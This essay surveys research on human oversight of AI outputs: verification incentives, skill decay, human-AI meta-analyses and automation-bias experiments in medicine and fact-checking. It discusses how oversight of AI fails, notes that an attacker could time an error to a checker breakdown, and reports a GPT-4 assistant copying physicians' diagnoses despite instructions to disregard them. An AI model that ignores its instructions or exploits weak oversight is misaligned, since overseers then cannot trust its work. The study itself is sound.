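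Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them log the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The job is also contradictory, because the firm installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator but asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

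Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because the daily work gives operators almost no practice. She argues from earlier studies, and part of her paper concerns people who must react within seconds. Programmers reviewing code have more time, so slow reactions matter less, but they depend just as much on knowing how the system works.

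### When checking isn't worth the effort

Bainbridge's operators fail even when they try, but a reviewer may also rationally decide not to try. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to do a task herself or give it to an AI system and, if she delegates, how much effort to put into checking. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and she redoes the task whenever she finds one. She picks the combination that leaves her best off after accounting for her effort.

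In the paper's main illustration, a right result is worth 8 points to the worker, a wrong one loses her 6, and she is right 75 per cent of the time when she works alone. We assume that doing the task or fully checking an answer takes 1 point of effort, and that using the AI takes none. Working alone then gives her 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5 points. Passing on unchecked AI answers gives her 3.1 points if the AI is right 65 per cent of the time and 3.8 if it is right 70 per cent of the time.

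The table shows two such workers as the AI improves. With a full check, the weak checker would catch a sixth of the AI's errors and the strong checker would catch two thirds.

| AI alone | Weak checker's choice | Weak checker's results | AI errors the strong checker catches | Strong checker's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% right | works alone | 75% right | 61% | 81% right |
| 70% right | delegates, no check | 70% right | 58% | 83% right |
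| 90% right | delegates, no check | 90% right | 27% | 92% right |
| 95% right | delegates, no check | 95% right | none | 95% right |

When the AI improves from 65 to 70 per cent, the weak checker's results get worse. She stops doing the work herself, although she is more accurate than the AI, because delegating saves effort, and she doesn't check its answers because she would find too few errors to justify the effort. This hurts the firm because it has more at stake in a right answer than she does. The strong checker always delegates, and her results are always at least as accurate as the AI's, but she checks less as errors become rarer and stops once the AI is right about 95 per cent of the time. Her skill has not declined, and neither checker is biased or mistaken about the AI.

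The weak checker switches all at once because the model makes every delegated task equally attractive. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount delegated, the switch becomes gradual. Their model also leaves out false alarms, so a check can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, which makes checking look better than it is.

The paper shows how to estimate the model's quantities from one clinician's diagnoses, but does not present this as a validation. Of 38 cases, the clinician alone got 17 right, the AI alone got 14, and the two together got 15. Under the model, these results imply a detection rate of 9 per cent, but that estimate depends on a net gain of one case over the AI alone.

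### What vigilance costs

If reviewers become less careful, a firm can pay them to stay alert. Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this costs more as the AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms may respond by delaying adoption, letting the AI run unsupervised, or choosing a less reliable AI.

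An invented example shows how that last choice can make sense. A careful review takes effort the reviewer values at €2 and catches 70 per cent of errors, while a glance takes no effort and catches none. The firm cannot see which she does, so it pays her a bonus for every result that turns out right. If the AI is wrong with probability p, careful review raises her chance of earning the bonus by 0.7 × p, so the bonus must be at least €2/(0.7 × p) to make the effort worthwhile for her. Each error that gets through costs the firm €10,000.

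| AI error rate | Bonus needed per right result | Firm's average cost per result, with review | Firm's average cost per result, without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €7 | €1,206 | €4,000 |
| 3% | €95 | €184 | €300 |
| 2% | €143 | €202 | €200 |
| 0.1% | €2,857 | €2,859 | €10 |

The firm pays for review when the error rate is 3 per cent but not when it is 2 per cent. As a result, the less accurate AI costs it less, €184 per result instead of €200. This happens only over a narrow range of error rates, and an AI that is wrong once in a thousand results is by far the cheapest. Even at that rate, careful review would prevent €7 of expected damage for €2 of effort, but nobody does it because the firm would be paying the bonus almost entirely for results that were right anyway.

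*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the problem is general. With a fixed bonus for each right result, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Cleverer schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month, might slow the growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, it must still rise without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes that payments can't be negative. A fine of €2,857 for each missed error would motivate the reviewer equally well and would rarely be charged, but few employees would agree to it. Professionals who can lose their licence face a similar penalty.

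Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the firm deliberately makes 5 per cent of the results wrong and pays the reviewer €57 for each planted error she corrects, careful review earns her about €2 per result on average (0.05 × 0.7 × €57). That covers her effort no matter how rarely the AI itself fails. The scheme works only if she cannot tell planted errors from real ones. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made all the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

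Keeping checkers vigilant also costs less when errors fall in predictable places. If all the errors of the 0.1 per cent AI fell within a recognisable 1 per cent of its results, a tenth of those results would be wrong, and offering a bonus of about €29 on each of those results would be enough. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also advises making inspection faster or easier, which reduces its €2 cost.

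### Skill that a good checker makes less valuable

An organisation can pay staff to try harder, but it cannot quickly restore a skill they have lost. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Li Gan and Eric Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. The organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for, knowing that unused skill fades.

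The model measures ability with d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory. Every output a reviewer reads leaves her with some degree of suspicion, which is higher on average for faulty outputs than for sound ones, though the two overlap. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is d′:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer who flags 5 per cent of sound outputs and 50 per cent of faulty ones has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If she became more suspicious, both rates would rise but d′ would stay the same. d′ therefore measures how well she can tell good outputs from bad ones, regardless of how readily she objects.

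When sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add. The total d′² is therefore 0.25 for what an untrained person would notice, plus the contributions from the reviewer's skill and the automated checker. The table compares organisations with weak, medium and strong checkers, all with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
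| Checker's d′² | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Staff skill (d′²) after a long spell without breakdowns | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker lets its staff's skill decline because skill adds little to detection while the checker works. If its staff were as skilled as the staff who have the weak checker, detection would rise only from 99.3 to about 99.9 per cent. With the weak checker, the same difference in skill raises detection from about 53 to 87 per cent.

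The organisation in this model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every missed error, so the loss is not due to complacency. Over the long run, it misses fewer errors with the strong checker (8.8 per cent) than with the weak one (15 per cent), although the checker is down a fifth of the time. The risk is highest at the start of a breakdown, before retraining takes effect, so an attacker who could choose when to introduce an error would do it then.

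The paper proves, for a simplified version with two periods, that a better checker never increases investment in skill and usually reduces it. The proof requires skill to add less when the checker is better, which in this model holds whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 per cent. That condition could fail for a tool whose output takes an expert to interpret. The model also assumes that people and checker contribute independent evidence, which would be false if their errors overlapped. The percentages in the table only illustrate the result, because they are based on assumed values for the rate of skill loss, the costs and the frequency of breakdowns, not on estimates from a real organisation. After clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, their doctors' detection rates fell in procedures done without it. This fits the model but does not show that lost practice was the cause.

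An organisation that unexpectedly loses its checker can partly compensate by flagging more work. In the illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent increases the strong-checker organisation's detection rate at the first failure from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. The extra false alarms do little harm if flagged work can wait, but if staff had to redo it immediately, they would introduce errors into some of it.

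### How much practice is enough

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) treat a worker's skill as insurance against the AI's failures. Keeping her involved lowers output today if the AI is better than she is, but it preserves her ability to step in. A more reliable AI makes this insurance less necessary and gives her fewer failures to learn from. In their model, her involvement can therefore be highest when the AI mostly works but still fails occasionally.

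*The Institutional Window* (2026) uses the same approach to calculate the share of cases people must work on to keep their skill constant:

share = γ/(γ + φπ)

The AI fails on a proportion π of cases, people learn from those failures at rate φ, and their skill fades at rate γ on cases they leave to the AI. If γ and φ are equal, people must work on 91 per cent of cases when the AI fails on one in ten, and on 99 per cent when it fails on one in a hundred.

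These figures are so high because the formula assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also considers people who learn from correct answers. If they learn half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the shares become about 65 and 66 per cent, so the AI's reliability hardly affects them. A reviewer who works out her own answer before looking at the AI's presumably learns from every case, including those the AI gets right.

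Aviation and nuclear power already require practice. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

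There is some evidence that recent practice matters. Among 126 airline pilots, it was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. This is a correlation, so it cannot show how much a given amount of practice would improve a pilot. Practice is also hard to track. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

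For AI reviewers, the equivalent would be a minimum amount of unaided checking and a regular test on cases with known errors. Staff also need spare skill, because training takes time. If skill falls by 10 per cent a month and new training takes four months to help, staff need 1.37 times the required skill (1/0.9³) when a breakdown begins to remain good enough until then. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

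### Does scrutiny use up the time that AI saves?

Even an alert, well-practised reviewer needs time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that human oversight is "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks that police forces want general-purpose AI to do.

They contrast it with narrow AI, such as a program that compares faces. The program produces a score with a known error rate, and an officer decides whether the match makes sense given everything else she knows. The program and the officer do different jobs, whereas a language model that summarises a case file does the analyst's own job. To find an error in the summary, a reviewer must know what the correct analysis would be. If she already knows, the model's work is redundant. Otherwise she has to read the file and work it out, which is what the force bought the model to avoid.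 The force therefore can't have both the full time saving and full scrutiny.

Checking an answer can take much less time than producing it. Finding the one clip in 300 hours of CCTV footage that shows a stolen van could take an analyst weeks, but confirming that the clip shows the van takes a minute. Relins and Birks treat being able to do the analysis as if it meant having already done it, but an analyst who could have found the clip herself still saves weeks if an AI finds it for her.

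The reply is weaker when the error is an omission. If the AI reports that the van appears nowhere, only someone who watches all the footage can confirm it. A reviewer can quickly compare each statement in a summary with the page it cites, but she has to read page 140 to discover that the summary left out a threat there. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, calls checks that take little effort "bounded" and argues that AI is most useful for tasks that have no such check.

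Research raises the same difficulty. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that auditing an experiment's code for subtle bugs takes the same expertise as writing it. Auditing may still be quicker, but on this view a less skilled person cannot take it over. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that an answer's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to check, since a brief answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate. Automatic tests help where they exist, but *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that someone still has to specify what novel work should do.

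Whether AI saves time therefore depends on the task. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a summary and 20 to check one written by AI, and has to rewrite three in ten. Each summary then takes her 38 minutes on average. If a proper check takes 50 minutes, the average is 68, longer than writing the summary herself. Even a perfect AI would then save only ten minutes per summary, unless she stopped checking properly. Relins and Birks are largely right about summaries of case files, where omissions matter. Their argument fails for tasks with a quick and reliable check, and it does not apply to a force that wants better analysis instead of faster analysis. That force could have the analyst write her own summary first, then use the AI's to find what she missed.

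Quick checks can still add up to too much work. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) considers fields such as patent examination and peer review, where anyone can submit material and no machine can certify that it is correct. Total review time is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each needs. A more accurate AI may encourage more submissions, and if their number grows faster than the error rate falls, more errors get through. There is evidence that overloaded reviewers become lenient. When US patent examiners are promoted and get less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. In Naito's model, which uses assumed growth rates, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years if the work grows by 30 per cent a year.

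## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

The formulas show when a person can improve on a machine. Only experiments can measure how often people do, and researchers have now run enough of them to pool the results.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

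On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. If scores follow a normal curve, a typical person with AI would beat about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combination did worse on average than whichever was better in each experiment, the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.23), so there was no complementarity. This second comparison is slightly too strict, because the better of two measured baselines may have scored higher partly by chance.

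The average conceals large differences between kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
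| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 effect sizes came from such tasks, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines human inspiration with routine filling-in that a machine can do. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

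The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. One of the pooled studies shows this because it used the same design and participant pool, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When it was to identify birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

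People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 bird photographs, and overturned at least four of its 73 right answers per 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. This agrees with the repair formula, in which a person's own accuracy helps determine how accurate an AI can be and still benefit from their checking. It also means that as AI systems overtake people on more tasks, more human-AI combinations will be less accurate than the AI alone.

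Most of the AI in these experiments was much weaker than today's. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss, which left open whether newer systems had ended the losses.

A second meta-analysis by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It shared almost no studies with the first analysis and, by 26 October 2026, included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrank the second effect to −0.20.

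The comparison of people and AI together with the better of the two alone uses 54 experiments, because only about one in eight measured the AI alone, and those 54 may differ from the rest. More than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result at any particular hospital or firm.

AI agents did almost all the work of the second analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. An agent built on another company's model rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the AI systems tested in the experiments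 are generally older than the agents that read the papers.

### Which cases to leave to people

A designer cannot work out from an average who should decide a particular case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) develops a method for this and tests it on fact-checking. In July 2024 the researchers recruited 1,501 Americans online and gave each 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants estimated how likely each statement was to be true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for every right answer. They also saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, which had no internet access. The researchers had calibrated its estimates beforehand.

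The method requires data on how often people are right at each level of the AI's confidence, to compare with how often following the AI would be right.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy when people see the estimate and decide |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure, and worse when it was confident. The best policy is therefore to let the AI judge every statement it rates less than 33 or more than 69 per cent likely to be true, and to give people the rest. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because the policy depends on a record of how people perform at each level of the AI's confidence.

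In September 2024 Agarwal and his co-authors tested this policy and several alternatives on new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident; otherwise people, without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident; otherwise people, with its estimate | 74.9% |

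Dividing the statements between people and the AI beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's estimate for the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from sending each statement to the right decision-maker rather than from people and the AI working on it together.

People lost accuracy on the confident cases partly because they tried less hard. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its confidence was 50 per cent. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort lowered accuracy only modestly, and that overconfidence lowered it much more. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their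 distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

The paper also estimates accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone is right 86.4 per cent of the time. Under the best division of work, people still judge 13.9 per cent of the statements, but accuracy rises only to 86.7 per cent. If people judged every statement with Sol's estimates in front of them, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent.

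These figures depend on people responding to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024, and people may respond differently now if they have come to trust AI more. Sol is also probably more accurate than its score suggests. The researchers examined 20 statements on which it disagreed with the official answer, and for 12 of them the official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's reading

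The fact-checkers were amateurs, and professionals might use an AI's estimates better. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, report an earlier experiment in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The experiment compared four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI system's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured performance by agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

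The AI, an image classifier published in 2019, agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 per cent of the radiologists did, but seeing its probabilities did not improve the radiologists' average performance. Seeing the clinical history, on average, brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists' verdict. The AI's input did not include the history, so the radiologists had useful information that it lacked.

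The radiologists took the AI into account, moving their estimates 18 per cent closer to its own. Its probabilities helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out in the average. Suppose a radiologist is rightly almost sure that a patient's lungs are clear, but the AI gives a 50 per cent chance of disease. If she moves halfway towards that figure, she may order a follow-up that the patient does not need.

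Someone who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's estimate would never do worse on average for seeing that estimate. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall. They also treated its reading as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray, so they counted shared evidence twice.

The professional radiologists and the amateur fact-checkers undervalued the AI for different reasons. In a simple model of belief, independent evidence should get a weight of 1. Agarwal and colleagues calculate in the fact-checking paper that the radiologists weighted their own evidence about right (0.87) but discounted the AI's (0.26), while the fact-checkers took the AI's evidence nearly at face value (0.8) but greatly overrated their own (1.6). *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found that people give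 the AI too little weight.

Both experiments nevertheless lead to similar advice. For the X-rays too, the best arrangement assigns most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. That would change if radiologists learned to combine the AI's estimate properly with their own judgment, but the experiment did not test whether training could teach them to do so.

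### Narrowing the person's options

Dividing the cases keeps people away from decisions they would probably make worse. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did something similar within each decision in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They removed the options that the AI rated as poor and let the person choose among the rest.

They tested this with a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, aiming to save as much forest as possible. An AI agent trained on the game scores every burning tile, and the system lets the player choose only among tiles that score close enough to the best one. A single setting controls how close the score must be, and it ranges from letting the player choose any burning tile to leaving the choice, in effect, to the AI.

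In all, 1,600 people played 16,000 games at many settings. The AI alone did much better than people who could choose any tile. The best setting left players a fairly narrow choice. Players at that setting did about 30 per cent better than unaided players and 2.3 per cent better than the AI alone, measured by how much forest caught fire.

The player and the AI together did better than either alone, even though the AI was better at the task, which the 2024 meta-analysis found to be the unfavourable case. In the terms of the repair formula, the player could no longer replace a good move with a terrible one, but could still correct the AI when several moves looked almost equally good. Players also didn't have to decide when to trust the AI, a decision the radiologists and fact-checkers made badly.

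The gain over the AI was small. The researchers used the same games to choose the best setting and to measure its advantage, which tends to exaggerate a small gain, although several other settings also beat the AI. They call the task a toy. The method can also do harm if the AI sometimes rates the right option very low, because the person then cannot choose it. For example, a mathematician would be worse off with an AI assistant than alone if it hid the one unusual approach that works.

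### Physicians working with a chatbot

A chatbot can explain its reasoning and answer objections, so working with one might avoid some of the trouble people have when an AI gives them only a probability. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians each worked through up to six written cases in a one-hour session between December 2024 and January 2025. A version of GPT-4 with special instructions made its own diagnosis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised both diagnoses. Some physicians saw the AI's opinion before answering. The others answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it.

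Two graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them. The scores below are the average share of available points, which graders gave for the reasoning and next steps as well as the final diagnosis.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians first, then the AI's opinion | 82% |
| AI's opinion first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

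The paper's abstract gives 90 per cent for the AI alone, apparently by rounding the median of 89.5. Either way, the AI alone scored at least as well as physicians who worked with it, though the differences were not statistically significant. The trial therefore found augmentation but no complementarity. An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4 found no significant gain for physicians, so the special instructions may have helped. But fewer of the physicians in the newer trial were first-time users of generative AI, which may also explain some of the improvement.

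The 75 per cent baseline comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the rise to 82 per cent may have come from having a second look. After the physicians saw the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The order also affected the AI. It had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but in a sample of 58 cases its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them, and 3 per cent when it had not. If the AI copies the physician's ideas, their errors overlap more and its second opinion is worth less. A hospital that wants physicians to think for themselves first could avoid this by having the AI produce its own diagnosis before it sees theirs.

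### Hints and unfinished work

In nearly all these experiments, a person judges an answer or chooses between answers. The person seldom gives the AI a hint, as Ana did when she told the agent to number the orders, or finishes the work, as she did when she wrote the last twelve lines herself. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The design of the meta-analysis also excluded tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone, where a hint or a finishing touch might matter most.

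The nearest thing to completion in the meta-analyses is a planned division of labour, in which the person and the AI do different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments. On average, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a finding that needs further testing, because they examined many factors without correcting for how many they examined, and experiments with divided work may differ from the others in other ways.

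Some evidence on hints comes from conversations between people and AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 39 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B alone. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Talking to Llama raised it by an estimated 16 points, although Llama was weaker than the average participant.

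People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This suggests that conversing with the AI helped, though the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

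People who were better at working out what information the AI had benefited more from using it, though they were no better at answering questions alone. The AI's replies also improved when a person's messages took more account of its perspective. A good hint may work the same way, by supplying what the AI lacks. But the participants gave the final answers themselves, so it is unclear how often they steered the AI to a solution and how often its incomplete reasoning helped them find one.

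A direct test of hints would let an agent retry problems it has failed to solve, with a hint on some and without one on the rest. The problems without hints are needed to measure how many the agent would solve just by trying again. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of five, and has just failed on 100 of them. With hints, it solves 30 on the next attempt. If each attempt has the same chance of success, it would have solved about 20 without help, so the hints account for only about ten. The researchers would also have to record what the helper knew, because hints from someone who has read the solution would be weak evidence about how much help people can give on an unsolved problem.

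When a person completes work that an AI started, the result should be compared with what that person could have produced alone in the same time. If Ana finishes an agent's half-written program in 40 minutes, the finished program, including any faults she inherits from the agent's half, should be compared with what she could have written from scratch in 40 minutes.

The effect of human intervention is hard to measure from published accounts of AI research agents. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems and found that code had been released for 83 per cent, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38 per cent. Without those, an outsider cannot rerun the agent from the point where a person intervened to see what it would have done on its own.

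### What short laboratory tasks cannot show

Most of these experiments use AI systems that fail often, because a session of about an hour would otherwise contain too few errors to study. GPT-4o was wrong about more than a quarter of the fact-checking statements. If a system were wrong once in a thousand cases, a participant who judged 30 would have a 3 per cent chance of seeing an error. Sessions this short cannot show whether people stay alert through months of correct answers.

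The fact-checkers also saw the right answer after every statement, so they could learn when to trust the AI. A programmer who approves a faulty change may not hear about it for months, if ever, and a radiologist may never learn that she missed something. Laboratory participants also have less at stake, since a wrong answer costs them a few cents, while a physician's mistake could harm a patient and lead to a lawsuit.

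Written cases leave out much of the work of diagnosis. The physicians in the GPT-4 trial received the patient's history, examination findings and test results in writing. In a clinic, someone has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and a mistake there can mislead both the physician and the AI. Written cases may also favour the AI, since language models' training text often includes similar cases.

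Finally, the way people use AI can change with practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. A one-hour experiment would have missed this change. The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as closely, and the rejection rate alone cannot show which.

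## Experiments on whether reviewers notice the machine's errors

Researchers can plant errors in a machine's output to test whether reviewers accept it because their trust is justified or because they aren't paying attention. Since the researchers know which outputs are wrong, they can count how many of the errors reviewers catch.

### Watching a machine while doing something else

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiments of this kind in 1993, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants worked at a simplified flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. An automatic system dealt with engine malfunctions but missed some, which participants had to spot on the gauges and respond to.

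In one experiment, 24 people monitored an automatic system for detecting malfunctions while steering and managing the fuel by hand. For half of them, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5 per cent or 56.25 per cent. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. People whose system had constant reliability noticed about 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose system varied noticed about 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

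In the other experiment, 16 people only watched the gauges. They caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy to see, and people in the first experiment missed them because they were busy with the steering and the fuel. Parasuraman and his co-authors concluded that relying on the machine is a way of dividing attention between tasks. When the machine's reliability stays constant, people have no reason to change how they divide their attention, even if the machine misses many failures.

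This suggests that a programmer who approves an AI agent's changes in between other jobs will catch fewer errors than one who does nothing else for an hour. But reducing distractions may help less with wrong diagnoses or subtle bugs, because these may be harder to recognize than a gauge in the red, even for a reviewer who is looking at them.

### Experience and training

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and beginners when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects both groups. Training and instructions do not prevent it, and it persists when teams make the decisions.

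The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that supports most of this but shows that experience does help. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

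| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that measured only their usual accuracy would not have learned who could catch an error. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

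In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues examined whether training in the use of AI protects physicians from being misled by its errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. Half the physicians were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

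Three physicians graded the reasoning in the answers, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. They did not know which group had written each answer.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

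These averages understate the harm from wrong advice, because the second group received sound advice in half its cases. If both groups did equally well on those cases, physicians in the second group got the first-choice diagnosis right in only about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted it. Those who did were presumably misled more often than the average suggests.

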